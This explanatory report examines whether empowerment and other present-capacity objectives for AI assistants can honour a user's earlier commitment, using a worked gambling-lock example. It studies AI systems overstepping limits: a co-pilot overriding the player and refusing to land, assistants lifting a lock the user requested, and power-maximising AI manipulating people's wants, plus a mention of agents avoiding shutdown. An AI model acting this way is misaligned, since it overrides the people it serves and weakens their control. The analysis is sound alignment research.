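# Respecting Past Selves' Preferences in AI Objectives Built on Present Capacity

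## What do empowerment and option-value objectives measure?

An AI system that assists a person needs a criterion for what counts as helping her. Most designs try to work out what she wants and pursue it. A smaller group instead uses present-capacity objectives, which score a situation only by what she can bring about from that point on, regardless of what she wants. The most studied of these is empowerment, a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much a person's choice of action can determine what happens next. It is close to a measure of option value, the worth of having alternatives open whether or not anyone takes them. Researchers have used versions of empowerment to train co-pilots for a simulated spacecraft, kitchen helpers in a video game and assistants for programmers.

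But people do not always want their options kept open. Sometimes they make a commitment, a decision meant to settle a later choice even if they want something else by then, and they may ask an assistant to hold them to it. An example makes it easier to judge whether an objective built on present ability can represent such a request.

Ana gambles online more than she would like. On Monday she asks her assistant, a program that controls the log-in to her betting account, to block the account on Friday night. Her salary arrives on Friday, and her rent payment goes out on Saturday. On Friday night she asks the assistant to unblock the account.

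In the first variant, nothing happens between Monday and Friday. The rent is still in the bank and Ana is tempted. In the second variant, she has learned that the landlord collected the rent a day early. She wanted the block only to protect the rent, so Monday's request no longer serves a purpose, and she would like to spend a little of what is left. Her words to the assistant may be the same in both variants. In this report, the earlier self is Ana on Monday and the later self is Ana on Friday. They are one person at two times, possibly with different preferences, and the labels don't imply any view about personal identity.

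### Counting futures in bits

Empowerment began as a motive for robots and simulated animals. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a utility function that a designer would not have to rewrite for every creature and task. They noticed that many things animals and people strive for give them more options. Social status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money gives a person more opportunities, and an Othello player with more available moves is on average better off.

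To measure this they treated the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by choosing a sequence of *n* actions, $A^n_t$. The world transmits the signal, perhaps with noise, and what arrives is $S_{t+n}$, the state that the agent's sensors register *n* steps later. The mutual information between the two, $I(A^n_t; S_{t+n})$, is the average number of bits that the arriving state carries about the actions. Empowerment is the largest value this can take, which information theorists call the capacity of the channel:

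$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a^n_t)} I(A^n_t; S_{t+n})$$

The maximum is taken over all the probability distributions from which the agent might draw its actions, so empowerment does not depend on how the agent actually behaves. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states in a technical note that empowerment is a property of a state, the environment's dynamics and the set of available actions, not of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing among those actions).

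Mutual information equals $H(S) - H(S \mid A)$, which is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the action, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If each option reliably produces a different outcome, the second term is zero, and the first is largest when the agent chooses evenly among its options. With *k* such options, the maximum is $\log_2 k$ bits, so one option gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. A hundred buttons that all have the same effect count as one option and give 0 bits.

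Suppose that on Friday, with the account blocked, Ana can reliably have an evening at home or an evening out. These two outcomes give her 1 bit of empowerment. With the account open, she can also bet on a match or play the slot machines, so lifting the block gives her four outcomes and raises her empowerment to 2 bits.

Unreliable options add less to empowerment. For example, two buttons might each produce their own outcome 90% of the time and the other button's outcome 10% of the time. Choosing each button half the time still maximizes empowerment, so $H(S)$ is 1 bit, but the uncertainty that remains once the button is known is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1$, or about 0.47 bits. Empowerment is therefore about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for two reliable buttons. If each button were equally likely to produce either outcome, empowerment would be zero.

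Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense, which matters for Ana. The companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), demonstrates this with an agent on a grid. When the grid is empty, the agent can reach 61 different cells in five steps, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61$, about 5.93 bits. Near a box that it can push, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can also affect where the box ends up. If the agent cannot sense the box's position, however, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) accordingly describe empowerment as a measure of control that an agent both has and can sense. Two outcomes count as different only if the model records a difference between them, and the formula does not specify what the model should record.

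The past plays a small part here by design, because Klyubin and colleagues wanted a function that did not need a long history of experience. They said the receiving end of the channel could include the agent's own memory, but only memory formed after the action begins. In the companion paper, they summarized the principle colloquially as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

### From a robot's motive to an assistant's objective

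The formula allows the agent doing the maximising to be different from the agent whose actions enter the channel. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) credits Salge and Polani with an early move in this direction. In 2017 they proposed a substitute for Asimov's laws of robotics, part of which was that the robot should keep the human's empowerment high.

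The attraction for designers is that such an assistant does not have to guess what anyone is trying to do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, built one by adding a term to the reward on which the assistant trains:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the human, the first term covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight of the human's empowerment. In their first test, a simulated human on a grid was trying to reach a goal but was hemmed in by heavy blocks, which the assistant could move. A rival assistant inferred the goal from the human's movements. When it had only two candidate goals, one of them correct, it did better than the empowerment assistant. With the human starting in the centre, it succeeded in every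 trial and took 2.57 steps on average, against 4.8 for the empowerment assistant. When the true goal was missing from its list, its success rate fell to 55%, while the empowerment assistant succeeded every time. The rival sometimes pushed a block onto the goal, and the human then stood still beside the block, leaving the rival no further movements to learn from.

Du and colleagues then ran a study in which twenty people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a craft down to a marked site, with a co-pilot that could override their controls. Channel capacity takes too long to compute during play, so the co-pilot's bonus instead used the variance of the craft's final positions over ten random simulated runs. The average success rate rose from 17% without the bonus to 33% with it. Players also rated their control over the craft higher with the bonus (4.7 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale),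 but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

The co-pilot's failures are more relevant to Ana's case. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the co-pilot overrode the player and hovered, so the craft never landed. They attributed this to excessive stability. One would also expect a score for reachable positions to discourage landing, even though the player wanted to land, because a craft on the ground can reach very few positions.

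Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach work in larger environments and changed the definition of empowerment. Their "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between the human's action and a later state under the policies that the human and the assistant actually follow, summed over time with a discount. They estimate it with two learned predictors of the future, only one of which takes the human's current action as an input. The assistant's reward is the gap between the two predictions, which shows how much the action mattered. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, the resulting assistant scored 91, against 69 for a random assistant and 5 for AvE. All the humans in these experiments were simulated.

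The same paper proves that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the human's expected reward, given a long enough horizon. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the human's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states and that every state remains reachable in the long run. The guarantee therefore applies to an average over everything a person might want. If someone like Ana wants one particular thing on Monday and another on Friday, it gives her no assurance about either. Myers and colleagues acknowledge the main danger, which is that a person may pursue a goal that limits her capacity to pursue others. Having a child, for example, leaves a family with fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to prevent them from having a child for that reason.

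Their new definition gives a different result for Friday night. Suppose that the tempted Ana, given an open account, would play the slot machines with a probability of 97% and spread the rest evenly over the other three evenings. Under her actual policy, her choice carries only about 0.24 bits about how the evening turns out. With the account blocked and an even choice between staying in and going out, it carries 1 bit. Effective empowerment, at least over that single evening, would therefore be higher with the block, whereas the 2005 formula gives a higher score without it. This result matches Monday's request, but the request does not appear in the calculation. The score depends on how predictable Ana is on Friday, and it would be the same if she had never asked for a block.

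An empowerment score also depends on whose ability it counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to empower its user can leave a bystander with less influence. Ana's earlier self is not a bystander, but her position is similar because by Friday she has no actions left to count.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which appeared at ICML in 2026, applies the idea to language-model assistants that people might use at work. It presents a method called Empower that needs only stored examples of human-written text. The method cuts each example at some point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the continuation is. The assistant learns to supply the continuation for as long as it stays predictable, then hand over to the person when the text could go several ways. This relates to empowerment because the mutual information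 between a person's next stretch of text and the future cannot exceed the entropy of that stretch. If almost anyone would type the same thing next, the person loses little influence by letting the assistant type it.

The Empower assistant was trained on 4,138 competitive-programming problems, with solutions written by a language model that stood in for the human programmer. Eighteen real programmers then compared it, without knowing which assistant was which, with an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit. Of these programmers, 78% preferred the Empower assistant (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31%. The two assistants' suggestions did not differ significantly in relevance. This is decent evidence that programmers like an assistant that finishes the obvious part and leaves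 the rest to them. But none of the participants had asked the assistant days earlier to restrict them, so the study did not test how it would treat such a request.

### Two penalties for closing off possibilities

Some measures, like the goal-based power metric of Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, count the goals a person could attain instead of the distinguishable states under their control. Two older measures, which also don't count those states, were motivated by a different worry, that an AI agent will do damage its designers forgot to forbid.

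Relative reachability is a penalty on states that have become harder to reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write $R(x; s)$ for the ease of getting from state *x* to state *s*, a number between 0 and 1 that falls with the steps required. They compare the current state, here *c*, with a baseline state *b* and average the losses over all *N* states, ignoring the gains:

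$$D(c, b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \max\big(0,\, R(b; s) - R(c; s)\big)$$

The agent's incentives depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, even a diner eating sushi. If it is the state that would have come about had the agent never acted, the agent may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and put the vase back to be smashed. The paper settles on the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step only. The first two baselines depend on the past, but only on how the world was or would have been, not on what anyone asked for.

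Attainable utility preservation generalises this from states to goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which may be random, and write $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ for the most that it could still earn under $R_i$ after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty adds up the changes relative to doing nothing, written ∅:

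$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The agent maximises its task reward minus a weighted and rescaled version of this sum. In small grid worlds, as few as five random reward functions produced cautious behaviour. The method penalises gains in ability as much as losses, because otherwise the agent could avoid a shutdown without penalty. That would be a failure of corrigibility, the disposition to let its principal correct it or switch it off. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to arbitrary scoring functions. The original version measures the AI agent's own abilities, as relative reachability does. Ana's assistant can lift the block and restore it a moment later, so neither act by itself changes much of what the assistant can do afterwards. To measure Ana's options, the penalty would need to use her attainable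 goals instead of the assistant's.

### A test for Monday's request

Any of these objectives represents Ana's commitment only if the account stays blocked on Friday because she asked for it to be. A rule against all late-night betting would keep it blocked whether or not she had asked, and so might effective empowerment, as the slot-machine arithmetic showed.

So compare two histories, where a history is the whole sequence of events that led to the present. In $h_1$ Ana asked on Monday for the block. In $h_0$ she asked for nothing, and the account is closed to her on Friday for some unrelated reason, say because the assistant closes it every night by default. Let everything else about Friday be equal: the rent, the evenings open to her, the strength of the temptation, the words in which she asks for access. Write $a^*(h)$ for the action that scores best on Friday after history *h*. The objective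 represents her commitment only if

$$a^*(h_1) \neq a^*(h_0)$$

In the tempted variant, this would mean opening the account after $h_0$ but, after $h_1$, keeping it shut or at least making Ana wait. A small deduction for breaking Monday's arrangement would not pass if it never changed the best action, since she would get her account back just as quickly either way.

An objective can pass without always doing what she asked on Monday. In the second variant, where the rent is already paid, opening the account may be the right choice after both histories. An objective could open it there and still give her request weight when she is tempted. An objective that kept the account shut in both variants because she had asked would also pass, but it would serve her badly in the second.

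## Can a score of present ability register an earlier commitment?

There is a short argument that a score of present ability can't register an earlier commitment. Its two premises come from the papers on empowerment, but the argument is this reference's own reconstruction. Those papers are about robots and simulated animals, so they had no reason to cover what follows for someone like Ana.

The first premise, state-dependence, is that on Friday the score of each action the assistant might take depends on the past only through the present state. The second, neutrality, is that the score counts the outcomes Ana can bring about and tell apart, regardless of what those outcomes mean to her. If both premises hold, a request that has left behind only a record of itself cannot change which action scores best. Then $a^*(h_1) = a^*(h_0)$, and the objective fails the test.

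### Same state, same score

Let $\sigma(h)$ be the state in which history *h* ends, and let $F(s, a)$ be the score of the assistant's action *a* in state *s*. Under state-dependence, the score of *a* after history *h* is $F(\sigma(h), a)$. If Monday's request has left no trace, $\sigma(h_1)$ and $\sigma(h_0)$ are the same state. Every action then gets the same score after both histories, so the same action scores highest.

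Klyubin and colleagues say only that their function doesn't rely on an "infinitely long history of past experience". This is weak support for the premise, since a function that used the past week's experience would also fit that description. Better support comes from their model, a causal diagram in which the state of the world at each step depends only on the state and action one step earlier. Given the present, the past therefore makes no further difference. Salge and colleagues likewise assign a value to each state and leave out the agent's path through the world.

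Memory does have one use, which is to help an agent that cannot observe the whole state work out roughly what situation it is in. Knowing this can raise the agent's average empowerment and never lowers it. Ana's assistant could likewise use Monday's request as a clue to how tempted she will be. But a bank statement full of Friday-night losses would be just as good a clue, and once her messages on Friday made the temptation plain, the request would add nothing.

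A resolution that Ana remembers and means to keep could affect Friday only through her behaviour. The 2005 formula ignores how a person actually behaves, so even the clue makes no difference to its result.

### Writing the request into the state

One reply is that the modeller can put anything in the state, including a variable *q* that equals 1 if Ana asked for the block and 0 if she didn't. The two histories then end in different states, so state-dependence still holds but no longer implies that they get the same score. The modeller can make any history part of the state in this way, if necessary by storing all of it, and automata that track commitments can do it with less storage.

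The argument therefore depends on the measure being neutral. Klyubin and colleagues present this neutrality as a strength, saying that their measure is universal because it does not depend on the task or on the "meaning" of actions and states. Their companion paper gives the example of a creature that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Selection for empowerment will preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash has any use. Mathematically, renaming the outcomes one for one does not change mutual information.

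For simplicity, suppose Ana's only choice on Friday night is whether to bet. With the account open after $h_0$, she can bring about two outcomes, "no bet" and "bet", so she has 1 bit. After $h_1$, again with the account open but with her request on record, the two outcomes are "kept" and "broken", so she still has 1 bit. With the account shut, she has one outcome and 0 bits after either history. Opening it therefore adds 1 bit whether or not her request is on record.

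Klyubin and colleagues found the same thing when they placed an immovable box on their grid and computed the agent's empowerment with and without a sensor for the box's position. The values had the same range in both cases, 5.86 to 5.93 bits, because nothing the agent did could change the sensor's reading. Monday's request is also fixed, since nothing Ana does on Friday can change the fact that she made it.

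A more detailed record would change the numbers, but opening the account would still gain Ana 1 bit. Suppose she can also cancel her request by entering a formal release, and the state records whether she did. With the account open, she has four outcomes (bet or no bet, released or not), or 2 bits. With it shut, she can still enter the release, though it has no effect, so she has two outcomes, or 1 bit. The formula also counts betting without a release as one more outcome in her favour.

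So a record doesn't change Ana's score. A working lock changes it in the wrong direction, from 1 bit to 0, and the assistant can restore the bit by removing the lock. The more effective the lock, the stronger the assistant's reason to remove it. If the lock let a single attempt to bet succeed one time in ten, Ana would keep about 0.05 bits, and removing the lock would gain about 0.95. Salge and colleagues note that, from the standpoint of empowerment, a score of zero is equivalent to the agent's death, but Ana has only stayed off a betting site. In the fuller version of her evening, in which she can also go out, the effect is less drastic, but the block still lowers her score by a bit.

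Effective empowerment, the version that Myers and colleagues use, partly escapes the argument. It depends on what a person would actually do, so a request that she remembers can alter the score by altering her behaviour. In the earlier case, the tempted Ana would almost certainly play the slot machines, so an open account was worth 0.24 bits and a shut one 1 bit. Now suppose that, after $h_1$, the memory of having asked makes her hesitate, and with an open account she would be equally likely to choose any of her four evenings. Opening the account is now worth 2 bits, so the assistant opens it. After $h_0$ she has no such memory, and the assistant keeps it shut. The best actions differ, as the test requires, but Ana's request leads the assistant to do the opposite of what she asked. A difference between the two actions is therefore necessary for representing a commitment, but not sufficient.

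### What a baseline preserves

Penalties for side effects are a more serious challenge to state-dependence, because most of them compare the present with a baseline that comes from the past. Krakovna and colleagues give a general form that covers both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, and *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, also treats the two as instances of one kind of measure. With *c* for the current state and *b* for the baseline, the penalty is

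$$d(c, b) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(b) - V_x(c)\big)$$

Here *x* runs over a list of things one might want, $V_x(s)$ is how well one could do at *x* starting from state *s*, and $w_x$ is a weight. The function *f* counts either losses only, as in relative reachability, or both gains and losses, as in attainable utility preservation. If *b* depends on the past, two histories that end in the same state can get different penalties.

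To apply this to Ana, we can have the penalty measure her options instead of the assistant's. There are two items, "bet" and "no bet", each with a weight of ½, and *f* counts gains and losses alike.

If the baseline is fixed when the assistant begins work, the assistant's choice depends on when Ana installed it, even though she wanted the same thing in each case. If she installed it on Sunday, with the account open, then keeping the account shut on Friday incurs a penalty of ½ and opening it incurs none, so the assistant opens it. If she instead moved to a new assistant on Tuesday, with the block already in place, then opening the account incurs a penalty of ½ and the assistant keeps it shut. A block that was in place on Tuesday for an unrelated reason would get the same protection.

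Another baseline is the state that would have come about if the assistant had never acted, which *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) traces to a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein. This baseline gives a worse result. The assistant set the block on Monday, so the account would be open if it had never acted. Keeping the account shut therefore incurs a penalty of ½ and opening it incurs none, so the assistant undoes its own work, just as the agent in the conveyor-belt example put the vase back to be smashed. For $h_0$, suppose that some other program shut the account and that the assistant can reopen it. The account would then be shut even if the assistant had never acted, so reopening it incurs a penalty of ½ and the assistant leaves it shut. The best actions again differ in the wrong direction, since the assistant lifts the block that Ana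 asked for and preserves the one that she didn't.

The baseline that Krakovna and colleagues settle on, in which the agent does nothing only at its last step, avoids this reversal. The account is shut a moment before Ana asks for access, whoever shut it, so opening it carries a penalty of ½ after both histories. But the baseline reaches back only one step, so earlier events again have no effect on the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues also extend the comparison into the future to catch delayed harms, such as harm to a vase placed on a moving belt. Scheduling a block for Friday would then already count as a loss on Monday, so the penalty would weigh against accepting Ana's request. If *f* counted only losses, the Monday penalty would remain, while opening the account on Friday would carry no penalty.

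All these baselines can protect earlier circumstances, such as an unbroken vase, but not earlier wishes, because a request by itself makes nothing easier or harder to reach. The weights don't reflect earlier wishes either. *Low impact agency* describes a variant of relative reachability based on future tasks, in which the weight on losing access to a state depends on how easy that state was to reach from the baseline, which is also a circumstance.

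A designer could still penalize broken commitments. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Armstrong and Levinstein stressed that measuring distance from a baseline requires a semantically meaningful description of the world. Such a description might include outstanding promises. The same paper reports that Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) had their agent learn a separate reward function for harmful side effects. That function could in principle cover broken promises. Either method might well work for Ana, but it would work because somebody had decided, or taught the system, that keeping a commitment is better than breaking one, which means giving up neutrality.

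### Are most human aims really aims at power?

Neutrality is a defect only if people care a good deal about which outcome they get. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay about future artificial general intelligence, thinks the worry is mostly misplaced. He argues that evolution built people to act roughly as if they were maximising their empowerment, and that the drives for knowledge, status and even fun derive from this. He makes an exception for sexual attraction and the love and altruism connected with it. For the rest he relies on convergence, the idea that the early steps of a long plan look much the same whatever people finally want, because health, money and allies help with nearly everything. A safe AI could then simply empower people, without needing a detailed model of anyone's values.

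If he is right, an assistant loses little by ignoring what Ana's outcomes mean to her. Her commitment was a way of protecting her options, since the block protected her rent money and paying the rent keeps her housed.

Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, objected that people want some things, such as friendship, beauty and fun, as ends. He calls these ends T and the power that helps people get them P. An AI that maximises P would help people gain power, but would then have a reason to stop them from using it up on T. Worse, it would have a reason to make them stop wanting to.

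In replies that Byrnes printed alongside his own text, Cannell partly concedes the point. He says empowerment stands in only for the long-term part of what people want, and a learned model of their short-term wishes would have to cover the rest. He also suggests setting a date, since the goal of maximising people's empowerment in 2048 does not depend on how they use it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that a stable goal of this kind would avoid the specific problem he had raised.

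Scoring at a fixed date could help Ana too. Suppose her assistant scores the options she will have on Saturday morning and can predict what she would do with an open account. It keeps the account shut on Friday night, and what she spends after Saturday morning doesn't affect its score. But if the designer chooses Saturday, the account also stays shut for users who never asked for that. If the date comes from Monday's request, the assistant passes the test, but only because the request has set part of its objective.

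A comment under Cannell's essay raises a case close to Ana's. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to a person on Tuesday. Or it could spend Monday brainwashing her into being more power-hungry, so that from Tuesday on she gathers resources more effectively herself. The commenter could not see how the formula would distinguish the good plan from the bad one. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans would do better to generate the wealth directly. That may be true, but it is a point about efficiency and does not depend on what the person wanted on Monday. He similarly thinks corrigibility is useful only if the AI did not start with the right objective, so on his view an instruction has no standing of its own.

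I think the objection about ends succeeds, at least where commitments are concerned.

Byrnes imagines replacing trust and friendship with a system of smart contracts that coordinates people better, and altering people so that they no longer feel either. They might be more empowered, but he would still count the change as a loss. Cannell's account may explain where a drive came from, but a drive that evolution favoured for its usefulness can still be an end for the person who has it. Someone who gives up meat on principle and asks her assistant not to order any gains no future options by it. Convergence therefore gives the assistant no reason to respect her request, although it does give a reason to protect Ana's rent.

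### Longer horizons and shorter lists of goals

The argument proves only that, under a score with both properties, Monday's request makes no difference on Friday beyond what it physically changed. It doesn't follow that such a score always favours opening the account.

With the 2005 formula, the open account scores at least as high as the shut one, whether the horizon is one evening or ten years, because whatever Ana can bring about with the account shut, she can also bring about with it open. This holds even though losing the rent would take away many of Ana's later options.

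The verdict changes if the assistant predicts what Ana will do and scores the situations she actually ends up in. The reward that Du and colleagues used does this when the assistant adds it up over time. Suppose that Ana has 3 bits of empowerment next month if she pays the rent and 1 bit if she doesn't, and that with an open account she has a 97% chance of gambling the rent away. Keeping the account shut gives 1 bit on Friday and 3 next month, for a total of 4. Opening it gives 2 bits on Friday and an average of 1.06 next month, for a total of 3.06, so the assistant keeps it shut. In the variant where the landlord has already collected the rent, next month is worth 3 bits either way, so opening the account gives 5 bits, keeping it shut gives 4, and the assistant opens it. Both answers are sensible, but the assistant would give the same ones if Ana had never asked for anything.

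The length of an assistant's planning horizon can also determine how much it interferes. Cannell describes a grid-world experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques in which an assistant tried to maximise the number of states that another agent could reach. The assistant did not know that a high reward lay at the end of a tunnel. It blocked the other agent's way when its planning horizon was short, because a tunnel offers few places to go, but got out of the way when the horizon was longer.

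Measures that count attainable goals, like the one by Heitzig and Potham, could register an earlier commitment in another way, because someone has to draw up the list of goals and could include the commitment. Suppose that the list for Friday contains only "get through the night without betting". Ana can attain this whether the account is open or shut, since she only has to refrain, so both options get the same score. The scores would differ only if they took her probable behaviour into account. On the earlier slot-machine figures, she has a 2% chance of not betting that night if the account is open, and a 100% chance if it is shut.

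It also matters why betting is off the list. If a designer removed it for every user, the account stays shut after $h_0$ as well. If Monday's request is the reason, the objective passes the test, but the list is no longer neutral, because the request now determines which outcomes count. A defender who wants to keep the list neutral could add to it instead. On Monday, Ana can settle what happens on Friday, and a score of her abilities might count that ability too.

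## Does counting the power to bind oneself solve the problem?

The ability to decide on Monday what happens on Friday is itself a power. Ana expects to be tempted to bet on Friday, and an arrangement she makes on Monday can prevent it only if her assistant won't drop the arrangement as soon as she asks. A defender of present-capacity objectives can therefore reply that the problem comes from scoring only her power on Friday. An assistant that scores her power on every day of the week, including Monday, has a reason to keep the account shut on Friday, without having to judge whether betting is good or bad.

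### Wanting a smaller menu

Economists have a theory of such arrangements. A menu, in their sense, is the set of options from which a person will choose later, and she ranks whole menus before she chooses from any of them. In 1979 David Kreps studied people for whom more options are never worse. With $A \succeq B$ for "menu *A* is at least as good as menu *B*", the condition is

$$A \supseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; A \succeq B$$

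This way of ranking menus suits someone who doesn't know what she will want later and so keeps her options open. The 2005 formula for empowerment ranks menus the same way.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self‐Control*, dropped this condition. In their terms, a person has a preference for commitment if she strictly prefers some part of a menu to the whole of it, so that $B \succ A$ for some $B \subset A$. In place of Kreps's rule they assumed set betweenness, under which the union of two menus ranks somewhere between them:

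$$A \succeq B \;\Rightarrow\; A \succeq A \cup B \succeq B$$

Neither rule implies the other. Set betweenness lets a larger menu be worse than a smaller one, but unlike Kreps's rule it never lets two menus combined be better than both of them separately. Together with some standard axioms, it gives each menu a value:

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

Here *u* measures how good the person judges an option to be in advance, and *v* measures how tempting it is. When the time comes, she picks the option with the highest *u* + *v*. The cost of self-control is the *v* of the most tempting option on the menu minus the *v* of the option she picks.

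Suppose that for Ana *u* is 1 for not betting and 0 for betting, and that *v* is 0 for not betting and 2 for betting. With the account open she bets, and the menu is worth 2 − 2 = 0. With the account shut it is worth 1, so on Monday she wants the block. If the temptation falls from 2 to 0.5, she no longer bets even with the account open. But the effort of resisting reduces the value of the open account by 0.5, to 0.5, so she still prefers the block.

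Set betweenness may be too strict. In a paper accepted in 2008, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini objected that it excludes plausible kinds of temptation. For example, Ana may not know whether the slot machines or the football will tempt her on Friday. A menu offering both could then be worse for her than a menu offering either one alone, which set betweenness forbids.

An assistant could adopt Gul and Pesendorfer's formula as its objective, but it would have to know *u*, which includes the judgement that an evening without betting is better. A neutral score leaves that judgement out. The defence doesn't need *u*, only a lock that still works on Friday. On Monday Ana is choosing between menus for Friday, and a working lock adds one more menu to her choices. By Kreps's rule, the extra menu can't leave her worse off on Monday.

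### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, worked out an objective of this forward-looking kind in detail. The goals that it counts are events, such as "no bet on Friday". For each goal *g* that a person might have, the assistant estimates $V(s,g)$, the probability that the event comes about from state *s* if she pursues it, given what the assistant itself will do. Her power in bits is then

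$$W(s) = \log_2 X(s), \qquad X(s) = \sum_g V(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

With *k* goals that she can reach for sure, this is $\log_2 k$, as with empowerment. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a goal that succeeds half the time adds only a quarter to the sum. For a single person the assistant's reward at each moment is

$$U(s) = -X(s)^{-\xi\eta}$$

and the assistant tries to make the total over time, usually discounted, as high as it can. The reward is always negative, and it falls faster as power runs out. With ξ = 1 and η = 1.1, going from four sure goals to two costs 0.25, while going from two to one costs 0.53.

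Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small simulated grid, where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. In all five training runs the assistant fetched the key, opened the door and moved aside, without any information about where the person wanted to go.

More important for Ana, the model includes commitments by the assistant. The state records which actions the assistant has ruled out for itself, so different histories of commitment count as different states. The model also assumes that the person pessimistically expects the worst action the assistant has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham make this assumption so that the assistant gains something by committing itself, and they say it is "not for realism".

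In one of the paper's examples, an assistant can do task A or task B, and a person can press one of two buttons. If the assistant does A regardless, she gets the same outcome whatever she wanted, so X = 1 and her power is 0 bits. If it plans to react to the buttons in some way but leaves them unlabelled, she can only guess. Each goal then succeeds half the time, so X = 0.5 and her power is −1 bit. If it binds itself to do A for one button and B for the other, a fully rational person gets whichever she wants, so X = 2 and her power is 1 bit. The assistant therefore commits itself, without guessing which task she prefers. The older measure gives no such incentive, because channel capacity doesn't depend on what a person believes about the assistant.

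### A goal that never changes

Ana seems to need an assistant that gains by making reliable promises. Whether it would promise her a lock depends on how the equations treat her goals, which they do in two ways.

The equations forecast which situations will arise by drawing a new goal for her at each step, independently of the last. Heitzig and Potham chose this so that the assistant would expect people to change their minds, which should help keep it corrigible. But the equations measure her power in a given situation by following a single goal from that moment until it succeeds or fails, so in this measure a change of mind never makes a goal harder to reach.

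Suppose Ana has no gambling habit and never acts by mistake. On Monday, the goal "no bet on Friday" counts as certain to succeed even with an open account, because the calculation for that goal assumes she will still want it on Friday and so will refrain. The goal "bet on Friday" is also certain to succeed, so her Monday score is X = 2 whether or not a lock is available. Offering a lock would not raise that score, and if she used it she would lose a goal on Friday, so the assistant has no reason to offer one.

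A lock gains value only if something other than a new goal can defeat the old one. In the equations, this can happen through habit or noise. With some probability a person acts from habit, and otherwise she chooses with some noise, picking better actions more often but not always. If habit makes Ana bet half the time whatever her goal, then "no bet" succeeds half the time with an open account and every time with a locked one. If she slips only one time in ten, the lock raises the success rate from 0.9 to 1.

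So the defence works for Ana only if Friday's temptation is a lapse from a goal she still has. If by Friday she really prefers to bet, the measure gives Monday's request no weight. This is a serious limitation, because a commitment is supposed to settle the later choice even if the person then wants something else.

### Monday's plan and Friday's choice

In the favourable case, a habit makes Ana bet half the time. The following example is hypothetical but uses the values of ζ, ξ and η from Heitzig and Potham's experiment. For simplicity, the score covers two moments, Monday and Friday, with equal weight, and the habit operates only on Friday.

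With an open account on Friday, "bet" succeeds with probability 1 and "no bet" with probability 0.5. That gives X = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and U = −0.78. With a locked account, only "no bet" can succeed, so X = 1 and U = −1.

Monday's score depends on what the assistant will do on Friday. If the assistant will honour a lock, Ana can reach either goal for certain by setting the lock or leaving it unset, so X = 2 and U = −0.47. If it will open the account whenever she asks, setting the lock is useless, so X returns to 1.25 and U to −0.78.

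| What the assistant does on Friday | Monday | Friday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the account locked | −0.47 | −1.00 | −1.47 |
| Opens it | −0.78 | −0.78 | −1.56 |

An assistant planning on Monday would keep the account locked, since −1.47 is the better total. By Friday, Monday's reward is in the past, so the assistant compares only the scores in the Friday column. Opening the account scores −0.78 and keeping it locked scores −1, so the assistant opens it. It has abandoned the plan that was best by its objective, even though the objective has not changed and nothing unexpected has happened. If Ana could foresee this on Monday, she would know that her lock was worthless.

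The result doesn't depend much on the numbers. The table assumes that Ana sets the lock. Averaging over both goals she might have on Monday, as the equations do, improves the total for honouring it to −1.36. Honouring the lock is then the better plan as long as her chance of not betting with an open account is below about 70%. On Friday, however, opening the account is better unless her habit makes betting certain. The goal of betting contributes 1 to the sum once the account is open, and any chance of reaching the other goal adds to that.

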